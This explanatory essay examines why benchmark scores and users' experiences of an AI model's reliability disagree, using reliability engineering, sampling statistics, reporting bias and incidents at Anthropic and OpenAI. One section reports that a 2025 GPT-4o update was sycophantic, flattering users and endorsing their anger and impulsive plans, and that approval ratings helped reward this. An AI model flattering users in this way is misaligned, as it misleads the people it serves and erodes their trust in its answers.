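# Why users and benchmarks disagree about how reliable an AI model is

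## What a user's verdict and a benchmark score each measure

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to requests in ordinary language, and most people use one through a service such as a chat application. Benchmark scores and users' verdicts are both evidence of whether such a service is reliable, but they often disagree. For a benchmark score, researchers assemble a fixed set of test tasks, run the model on them, and publish the share it passes under a fixed scoring procedure. A user's verdict is based on what they remember of using the service for their own work.

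Suppose a model answers 95% of a benchmark's tasks correctly, and a regular user says it gets about one request in eight wrong. Both statements can be true, because the error rates of 5% and 12.5% come from different tasks, conditions, marking, sample sizes and dates. The benchmark's makers chose its tasks, while the user's tasks came from their job. The testers ran each task in a fresh session with settings they chose. The user typed in haste, often in the middle of a long conversation, through an application that adds its own instructions. The testers marked every answer against a key, whereas the user judged only the answers they read closely enough. The test may have included thousands of tasks, but the user is probably drawing on a few dozen, some of them half remembered. The testers also finished in a particular week, perhaps before the operator last changed the service, while the user's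 experience covers months.

### What counts as reliable, and who decides

*Software Reliability Theory* cites a 1991 definition from the American National Standards Institute: software reliability is the probability that a program runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. Applied to a language model, reliability is the probability that the service will give specified users what they require, without failure, over a specified future use.

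The definition concerns future performance, whereas a benchmark score records tests already run. Under the definition, reliability also depends on the length of use. If a model fails 5% of requests, and each failure is independent of the others, its chance of completing twenty requests in a row without a failure is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At a failure rate of one in eight, the chance drops to about 7%. Someone who needs twenty good answers in a row to finish a piece of work therefore has some grounds for calling even the model with the 5% failure rate unreliable.

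Engineers describe "stated use" with an operational profile, which records how often each kind of request, under each condition of use, occurs for a given user or group. The term comes from John Musa's work at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) called it a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Musa (1999) gave a profile for a telephone service that covers every operation, beginning with answered voice calls to customers without a pager (probability 0.18), unanswered calls of the same kind (0.17) and fax calls (0.15).

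Once there is a profile, the probability of failure on the next request is a sum. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets it out for a simplified safety system, and in slightly plainer notation it reads:

failure probability = Σ P(x) × F(x), added up over every possible request x

P(x) is how often request x occurs in the profile. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that request and 0 if it does not. A language model can answer the same request well one time and badly the next, so for a language model F(x) is the share of attempts that fail. If a fault in Musa's telephone service made every fax call fail and affected nothing else, the failure probability under the profile above would be 0.15. For an office where only one call in a hundred is a fax, the same fault would give a failure probability of 0.01.

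The values of F come from a scorer, which software testers call an oracle. It may be a rule, a program, a person or another model. According to *Software Reliability Theory*, a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service, which would make the user's verdict correct by definition. Zhao separates the failure from the judgement about it, because a scorer can miss failures and can also mark acceptable answers as wrong. Zhao's usage is better for comparing a user with a benchmark, since it allows either to be wrong. It also separates two rates that everyday speech treats as one. The true failure rate is the share of a user's requests that fail by an agreed standard, whether or not the user notices. The perceived failure rate is the share that the user believes failed, and "one in eight" is a perceived rate. The benchmark's 5% is likewise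 only the share of answers that its scorer marked wrong.

It can be hard to agree on a standard. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim means something only when it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Under their definition, a correct answer is a failure if the model reached it by invalid reasoning, and declining to answer is a success if the model recognises that its reasoning lacks support. A scorer that only compares final answers with a key would mark the first case as a success and the second as a failure.

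Users who call a model unreliable often mean something broader than wrong answers. Chillarege (2024) observes that most people associate "software reliability" with endless frustrations with modern software, while the researchers who defined the term meant the failure of running software, often an outright stop. A user may be complaining about slow replies or needless refusals, so it helps to ask what the problem was before comparing the complaint with a score.

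### Reliability as a property of a model and its users

Zhao's paper concludes that reliability is a property of a model and its users together. Two people can run the same program and face different chances of failure because one sends inputs that trigger a fault more often than the other. They may also require different things of it. So no single figure can describe a model's reliability for all its users.

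Researchers have several explanations for why a high-ranking model can disappoint. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, the test may cover too few kinds of task, or small changes in the wording of a prompt may shift the results. Zhao accepts these explanations but argues that fixing these problems would not remove the main difficulty, because a benchmark score summarises behaviour on selected tasks, while a reliability claim concerns failures in someone's future use. A score can still be evidence for such a claim, but only if the test tasks resemble a sample of the intended use or someone supplies an argument that connects the two, for instance by reweighting the results to the user's own mix of tasks.

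Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, wrote that perceived reliability "will vary considerably from one user to another", and called it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites. They also warned, in a point directly relevant to benchmarks, that the methods of the time could not use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody knew how to characterise the stress that an environment puts on software. In the later *Software Reliability and Dependability*, they named a shift towards user-centred measures as a direction for research.

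Zhao mostly adds reasons why the estimate is harder to make for language models. A task may take several turns, so it is not obvious where one request ends and the next begins. Many outcomes are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong, and the people or models judging them make mistakes. Earlier replies influence later ones, so 2,000 responses can carry much less information than 2,000 independent trials. One wording of a request can produce an acceptable answer while another wording of the same request produces a wrong one.

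*Reliability is a user-specific property* is a position paper, as Zhao acknowledges. Published studies support individual parts of the argument in the settings they examined, but nobody has validated the proposed method from end to end. Nobody has shown, for example, that an operational profile drawn up for a group of users predicts the failures the group later meets. Zhao also accepts that records of use will sometimes be too thin or too selective to support any estimate, in which case assessors should report that the claim lacks support. The claim that a score alone cannot establish reliability for a particular user deserves more confidence than the claim that assessors can measure user-specific reliability for language models in practice, at a tolerable cost. The first follows from the sum above and is supported by decades of experience with ordinary software, while the second has not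 yet been demonstrated.

### Finding faults and estimating how often they occur

Benchmarks differ from reliability tests in purpose as well as content. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, separated two goals of software testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for defects wherever they seem likely, so that someone can remove them. In operational testing, the tester gives the program the same mix of inputs it will meet in service and waits for failures. Zhao, who calls the second kind acceptance testing, compares the two to driving lessons and the driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, so the number of mistakes in a lesson is a poor guide to how often the learner will make one on an ordinary trip.

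The gap between the number of faults and the rate of failure can be very large. The classic evidence comes from Edward Adams, who analysed design errors that customers had reported in IBM software. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) dates the reports to 1975 through 1980. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) summarises Adams's figures for nine major products, grouping the faults by the average time one user would wait for a given fault to cause a failure.

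| Average wait for a failure from one such fault (years of use) | Share of all faults | Share of the failures a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is each group's share of faults divided by its waiting time, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. IBM heard of them only because it had so many customers. Five thousand installations running at once would meet any one of these faults about once a year. The two rarest groups made up 61.6% of the fixes but 2.9% of the failures that a typical user would see, while the two most frequent groups made up 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of those failures.

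Zhao illustrates this with a comparison. Removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100 ÷ 5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure once in five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. An engineer who accurately reported 100 repairs in the first case and one in the second would mislead the user about which improved reliability more.

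Researchers dispute how far this counts against fault-finding. Cobb and Mills calculated from Adams's data that testing by expected use, or operational testing, lengthens the time between failures 21 times as effectively as coverage testing, in which testers try to exercise every path through the program. Mills (1993) put the advantage at about 30 times in *Zero-Defect Software*. Both calculations assume that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one, and both come from advocates of a development method built on usage testing. Frankl and colleagues set out to compare the approaches without prejudging the result, and found special cases in which each produces the more reliable program. Debug testing does well when testers guess correctly where the serious faults lie. Operational testing depends on a profile that accurately represents use, but it also yields an estimate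 of reliability, which debug testing alone does not.

Zhao places benchmarks made of deliberately difficult tasks closer to debug testing. Such a benchmark can expose many weaknesses that a particular user will rarely encounter, and it can miss one that regularly spoils their work. The parallel with IBM's software is inexact because Adams counted faults in program code, which engineers could repair one at a time, and a language model has no comparable list of defects. But even for ordinary programs, Frankl and colleagues doubt that "the fault" behind a failure is a precise idea, since two debugging teams given the same program might well identify different sets of faults. Failures per request are easier to define than faults, and they are what a user experiences.

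A user can find a model less reliable than its benchmark score suggests, as in the running case, or more reliable. Someone who uses a model only for routine letters might see almost no failures and have good reason to trust it, even though it passes only 60% of a very hard test. Another user might trust the same model because they never notice the kind of mistakes it makes. Neither a user's closeness to the work nor a benchmark's large number of tasks guarantees an accurate measure of how reliably the model handles that user's requests.

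A series of checks can help explain a particular disagreement. How much can the user's few dozen requests show? Did the service change between the test and the user's requests? Do the test's tasks, wording and conditions resemble the user's, and does its scorer count the same answers as successes that the user would? How well does the user tell wrong answers from right ones, and has seeing the model make mistakes changed how they judge it? If these checks don't explain the gap, a new measurement is needed, using the user's own kind of requests and a standard that both sides accept.

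## What a handful of failures can and cannot show

Most regular users of a model will see it fail at some point, even if it rarely fails. Suppose each request fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of a user's n requests succeed is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the failure rate is 2% and each user makes 50 requests, about 36% of users (0.98^50) will see no failures and about 64% will see at least one.

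| True failure rate | At least one failure in 10 requests | In 30 | In 50 | In 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 12.5% | 74% | 98% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A user's statement that a model "has got things wrong for me" is therefore weak evidence of how often it fails. For every service in the table except the best, nearly all users could truthfully say this after 200 requests. The number of failures is stronger evidence, provided the user also knows how many requests they made.

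### What a user's own tally supports

Suppose the user who puts the failure rate at one in eight has counted five failures in 40 requests. The 95% binomial interval, a range of true failure rates that fit this count reasonably well, runs from 4.2% to 26.8%. If the true rate were 4.2%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of five or more failures in 40 requests, and if it were 26.8%, there would be the same chance of five or fewer.

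The benchmark's 5% failure rate lies just inside the confidence interval for the user's five failures in 40 requests. If the service really failed 5% of requests like this user's, about one user in 21 would still see five or more failures in 40. The tally is some evidence against the 5% figure, but bad luck could explain the whole disagreement. One failure in eight requests would show far less, since its interval runs from 0.3% to 53%. With 25 failures in 200, the interval would be roughly 8% to 18%, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the disagreement.

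Benchmark scores have intervals too. If a model fails 50 of 1,000 test tasks, the interval for its failure rate is about 4% to 6.5%. Both intervals account only for chance in which tasks were sampled, not for marking errors, so a user who overlooks wrong answers will get an interval that is too low.

A user who has seen no failures in n tries can also set an upper limit on the failure rate p. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no failures is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for monitoring drug safety, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

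For 30 requests without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 10% on the failure rate, and the exact calculation gives 9.5%. A service that fails nearly one request in ten could therefore produce such a record. A user would need about 150 requests without a failure to bring the bound down to 2%. The 95% confidence level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* offers a formula for other levels. At 80% confidence, the bound for 30 requests without a failure is about 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a user who reports no trouble with a model after skimming its answers.

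The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. The drug-safety review points out that, for a side effect nobody observed in trials, the rule can give a frequency higher than the true one. Similarly, thirty requests without a failure do not make 10% the likely failure rate. How likely that rate is depends on what the user had reason to believe beforehand.

### Adding what was known beforehand

Suppose that, based on experience with similar services, there is a 90% chance that this one fails 2% of a user's requests and a 10% chance that it fails 6%. These are the base rates, the chances before the user has any evidence of their own. The user then counts three failures in 50 requests, which is 6%.

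Three failures in 50 have a probability of about 6.1% if the true rate is 2%, and about 23.1% if it is 6%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.8 for the worse state. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 3, so three failures contribute a factor of 27, but the 47 successes together multiply it by about 0.14. The odds on the worse state were 1 to 9 beforehand and become 3.8 to 9, which is a probability of about 30%. The better state is still more than twice as likely, even though the observed failure rate is exactly 6%.

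| Failures in 50 requests | Likelihood ratio for the 6% state | Probability of the 6% state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 30% |
| 4 | 11.9 | 57% |
| 5 | 37 | 81% |

A single failure in 50 requests is evidence in the service's favour here, because a service that failed 6% of requests would usually have failed more than once. The result also depends heavily on how likely each state seemed beforehand. Someone who thought the two states equally likely would put the probability of the worse one at 79% after three failures. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same tally and still disagree, because one started from a strong benchmark score and the other from suspicion.

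The 90% and 10% are invented for the example, and real services can have failure rates other than the two considered here. The calculation also assumes that the user chose the 50 requests without regard to how they went, and users easily break this condition. If someone starts counting after a bad morning, or remembers a particular week because of its failures, the ratio of 3.8 no longer holds.

### Why true reports can fill a forum

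People who post on forums also select evidence by its result, but on a much larger scale. If a million people each send 50 requests to the service with the 2% failure rate, about 78,000 of them will see three or more failures. If one in a hundred of those people writes about it, there will be about 780 posts, all of them true. A reader who treats one of these posts as if it came from a randomly chosen user would apply the likelihood ratio of 3.8. But with a million users, such posts are practically certain to appear whether the failure rate is 2% or 6%, so finding one barely changes the odds.

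Forum readers can't work out the failure rate from the number of posts alone. At a 6% failure rate, about 584,000 of the million users would see three or more failures. If only one in 750 of them wrote about it, the forum would again receive about 780 posts. To estimate the rate, readers would also need to know how many requests users made in total and how likely a failure is to produce a post, and they usually know neither.

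Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects that patients and doctors report voluntarily. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that "rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports", and that publicity and a product's time on the market can influence the number of reports. According to the drug-safety review, regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule of three, not the rate of voluntary reports, when they assign a frequency to a side effect discovered only after a drug went on sale.

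Databases of AI incidents are also a biased sample of failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring (2026)* describes how cases reach them through a funnel. Someone must be able to detect the harm and must recognise it as an AI failure. A record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. The biases at these stages multiply. If half of the remaining cases got through each of the six stages, one in 64 would reach the database, and a change at a single stage could double the count while the harms stayed the same. *From Incidents to Insights (2025)*, which draws on one of these databases, notes that accumulated reports typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. It adds that one prolific contributor often supplies many of the reports on an incident. *Safe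 by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice (2026)* studied 1,331 incidents involving children and found that this kind of evidence favours acute and socially alarming events, so harm that builds up slowly is easy to miss.

A single accurate report is still enough to show that a type of failure exists. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) classified 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. Problems of validity and reliability were the most frequent category. Among the other complaints, privacy was more prominent for Gemini and security for Claude. Such a collection gives testers a list of problems to look for, but it cannot show which chatbot fails most often per request. The researchers had no count of requests, and they gathered top-ranking posts, which Reddit users had selected by voting.

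### Who speaks up

Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, analysed more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that people with extreme opinions are more likely to post, which leaves moderate experiences under-represented. Columbia Business School's summary of the research, *Why online reviews are mainly positive*, reports that people with favourable opinions were much more likely to post than those with negative or moderate ones. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) cites work that points the other way, in which people who seldom wrote reviews were especially likely to write negative ones. The direction of the bias therefore varies with the platform and the reviewer, so a reader cannot correct for it by discounting every complaint by a standard amount.

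Customers who review a product unasked rate it differently from those who are asked. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) compared reviews at four large online retailers. Verified buyers who wrote after an email prompt gave ratings up to half a star higher than people who came to the website unasked. The prompted ratings also stayed steady over time, while the unprompted ones drifted down.

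In October 2019, the game store Steam began asking players for a review after about three hours of play, and the number of reviews roughly quadrupled, from some 17,000 a day to about 70,000. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared reviews written just before and just after the three-hour mark, using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. Once the prompt was in place, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just after the mark as just before it. The jump in the share of positive reviews at that point was also 6.6 percentage points larger than before the prompt, even though the games had not improved at the three-hour mark. The overall score still fell when developers acknowledged a failure in their own announcements, by 2.9 points after the prompt was introduced, compared with 1.0 before. A sudden rise in complaints can therefore indicate a real change, even where the usual level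 of complaints can't be used to work out a failure rate.

The best figures for AI assistants come from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant at Google. The 372 developers in the sample exchanged about 36,000 messages with the assistant and used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. The researchers also used a language model to classify the mood of the developers' messages, and found about 7% negative and 1% positive. They suggest this is because a dissatisfied developer has to complain or clarify to get a better answer, while a satisfied one can move on. *Feedback by Design* (2026) likewise describes feedback to chat assistants as sparse, noisy and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting an answer.

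So few people press the buttons that a small difference in who presses them can outweigh a real difference in failure rates. Nam and colleagues recognise that the 7% is not a failure rate either, because a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

### Failures that come in runs

All the calculations so far treat requests as independent, but a user's requests rarely are. An early misunderstanding in a conversation can spoil every later reply. Zhao adds that causes within the service can also link failures, such as an incident that affects several requests, a stored answer that the system reuses, or how it routes requests to its servers. In 2025, a routing fault repeatedly affected the same users.

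When failures cluster, fewer users see them, but those who do see more of them, even if the average failure rate stays the same. Take the 2% service again and suppose that each user's 50 requests fall into ten conversations of five, in which either all five replies fail or none do. The chance of meeting any failure drops from 64% to 18%, because there are now ten independent chances of failure instead of 50. But everyone who meets a failure meets at least five. Among a million users, about 183,000 would have three or more failures to report, compared with 78,000 under independence, and 817,000 would have none. The forum would have more users reporting repeated failures and more users defending the service.

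Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. For requests in clusters of equal size m, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are. At 0 they are independent, and at 1 each cluster succeeds or fails as a whole. The formula comes from the variance of a sum. Each of the m outcomes in a cluster contributes its own variance, and each also varies together with the other m − 1, to a degree set by ρ. Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent requests that would carry the same information.

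With five requests per conversation and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so 50 requests give about as much information as 17 independent ones. Three failures in 50 independent requests would give a 95% interval of about 1% to 17% for the failure rate. The corrected interval runs from well under 1% to nearly 30%. Thirty requests with no failures, spread over six such conversations, are equivalent to ten independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 9.5% to about 26%. These corrected figures are approximate because the formula works best with many clusters. A user with ten conversations cannot estimate ρ precisely but can try a range of values. With ρ at 0.1, the 50 requests are equivalent to about 36 independent ones, and with ρ at 1, they are equivalent to ten.

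Test results need the same correction. If a benchmark's 1,000 questions come in groups of ten about the same document, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 and the questions give about as much information as 357 independent ones. The margin of error around a 5% failure rate grows from about 1.4 percentage points to 2.3.

### How people read rare events they have sampled

Few users keep a tally. They form an impression as they go, and psychologists have studied how people do this with lotteries. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds and payoffs. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, seeing one outcome per press, before making a choice that counted. One problem was a choice between an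 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points. Only 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, against 88% of those who had sampled it. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every problem, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its true probability warranted.

Much of this follows from small samples. The students typically stopped after 15 draws in all, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. A model's users also judge from small samples. Users who each send 30 requests to the 2% service see 0.6 failures on average, but about 55% of them see none. The rest see at least one, so they observe a failure rate of 3.3% or more. No user observes the true 2%, even with a perfect memory.

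Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events when they learn the odds from experience. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and concluded that they explain almost all of it. Prospect theory, the standard account of choices between described gambles, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. Most of the students' choices contradicted the theory when Fox and Hadar used the true odds, but agreed with it when they used the frequencies each student had seen. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates had a median correlation of 0.97 with the observed frequencies. On this account, people judge the outcomes they have seen accurately but have seen an unrepresentative sample. Barron and Ursino (2013),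 in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average difference between reading the odds and sampling them was 9.7 percentage points, compared with 36 in the original study. It was about 20 points when one option was certain and nearly vanished when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, and in 36% of trials people never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. But in trials where the observed frequencies closely matched the true odds, a difference remained in five of the six problems with enough data, so sampling error is probably not the only cause.

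Recent outcomes may also count for more than earlier ones. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half 59%, although later studies have found this effect only sometimes. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns (2025)* summarises research in which people chose repeatedly and their sensitivity to a rare event fell for about three trials after it happened, peaked about 12 to 15 trials after it, and then faded. A user's opinion of a model might similarly depend on when someone asks for it.

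Later work has also separated rare events that people missed from those they saw. *Is There a Description–Experience Gap* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) reviews studies that modelled choices from the outcomes each person had actually observed. In those studies, people gave too much weight to rare events they had seen, and overweighted them more than people who had read the odds. These lottery studies did not test users of AI models. If users behave in the same way, small samples would lead those who had met no failure to think the service safer than it is, and many who had met one to give it more weight than its frequency deserves.

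Someone who compares a published score with their own history of using a model is comparing a description with experience. In two experiments, Tiede and colleagues had people choose between a gamble whose odds they had read and another they had sampled. They showed no general preference for either, and they weighted the probabilities of both in the same way. So at least with lotteries, people do not automatically trust their own sample over a published figure, or the reverse.

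## Checking whether the service itself has changed

The calculations so far assume a fixed failure rate. But a service may change between a benchmark test in March and a user's verdict in May while keeping the same name, so both results can be accurate. An operator can change what users receive without replacing the model, and often without telling them.

### Why the tested model may not be the one in use

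Training a language model produces a fixed set of numbers, its weights. Users reach the model through a harness, the software that adds a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't normally see), controls how much of the earlier conversation the model receives, and supplies tools such as web search. The choice of harness can change a score considerably. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, OpenAI's GPT models did better on programming tasks through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, than through a plain command line. The gap ranged from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5.

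The harness also sets a default effort level, which controls how long the model reasons before answering. More reasoning usually gives better answers but costs more and takes longer, so testers may choose a high setting while an application defaults to a lower one.

The operator routes each request from the harness to one of many servers. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three makes of chip, each of which needs its own software. Some harnesses also pass parts of a task to a smaller model. According to InfoQ (2026), Reddit users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, hands work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than people expect, and that this is visible only in detailed logs.

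An operator may replace a model but keep its name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch. Anyone who compared a user's opinion of GPT-4o with a benchmark score during that year needed to know which version each was based on.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, Claude users began to report worse and less consistent answers. The reports at first looked like ordinary variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic attributed them to three overlapping faults.

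The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

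Even if only 0.8% of requests had gone to the wrong server at random, 30% of users would have met the fault within 45 requests each. The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages probably went there too, and bad answers came in runs.

How often people encountered the fault also depended on how they accessed the model. On Amazon's Bedrock, it affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI less than 0.0004%. A company that used Claude through Vertex AI therefore had good reason to doubt Claude Code users' well-founded complaints.

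The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies. The third fault affected how the software chose each token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made that method discard the most probable one. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until 26 August, when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

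Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not show the decline that users described. According to McAllister, the evaluations were too insensitive, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in question. The reports seemed to contradict one another because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

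Many of those users suspected that Anthropic was cutting quality to save computing power. The company denied this and said bugs alone caused the problems. If that is correct, the users were right that the service had got worse but wrong about the reason.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the next wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, to three changes in the harness.

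| Change | In force | Models affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster replies that users found less intelligent |
| Bug in the clearing of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| System prompt limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Poorer code |

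In the first change, Anthropic deliberately made medium effort the default. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting but much shorter waits, and it told users about the change in a dialog. The second change was meant to make sessions that had been idle for more than an hour cheaper to resume, by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. The third was an instruction to the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task required more.

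None of this affected the API, which other software uses to send requests directly to a model. A benchmark run through the API in March therefore still described the API fairly, even though the same model had become worse for people who used it through Claude Code.

At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Staff often worked with a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments masked the idle-session bug, which had also passed human and automated code review. The length limit had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of testing. Engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

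Before Anthropic published these findings, outsiders had tried to prove the decline, with mixed results. VentureBeat reported that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, had analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and concluded that since February the model had reasoned less and stopped work early more often. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that one change Laurenzo cited only hid the reasoning, but acknowledged that the defaults for reasoning had changed.

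A much weaker claim spread further. BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, which a single bad answer could explain. Users were right that Claude Code had got worse, but this result was poor evidence for it.

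The dispute also damaged trust. Fortune (2026) quoted users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier replies, and one who, even after the company's explanation, still doubted that it had fixed everything. InfoQ quoted another user, who objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with one system prompt and then changed the prompt.

### When user ratings pointed the wrong way

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that users' reactions can mislead an operator too. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, evaluations on fixed test sets generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's. But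 some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released the update anyway, finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. None of its evaluations measured sycophancy, so good scores were little evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. The A/B test recorded approval, which flattery may well increase. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and its early assessment was that this had probably made the problem worse.

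In this case a few expert testers noticed something that a large set of measurements didn't detect. That is a reason to investigate such impressions, but one success isn't enough to tell how often expert testers feel that a model is off when nothing is wrong. OpenAI now treats qualitative concerns as a possible reason to block a release.

### Complaints with no clear fault behind them

The best-known early dispute concerned GPT-4. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions and reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated programs that ran without edits from 52% to 10%. Many users took this as proof of their complaints over the previous weeks that the model had got worse.

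Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the study showed a change in behaviour but gave no good evidence of lost capability. The original prime test used only prime numbers. When they added composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could do the task. The June version had also begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the coding test counted as a failure to run even if the code inside was correct. But for a user whose software broke when the formatting marks appeared, the service had become less reliable, even if the model could still do everything it could do before.

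In August 2024, many users complained that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got worse. Anthropic replied that its initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that it had changed neither the model nor the software that runs it. The complaints look like a false alarm, though even a year later Anthropic's evaluations were not sensitive enough to detect three real faults.

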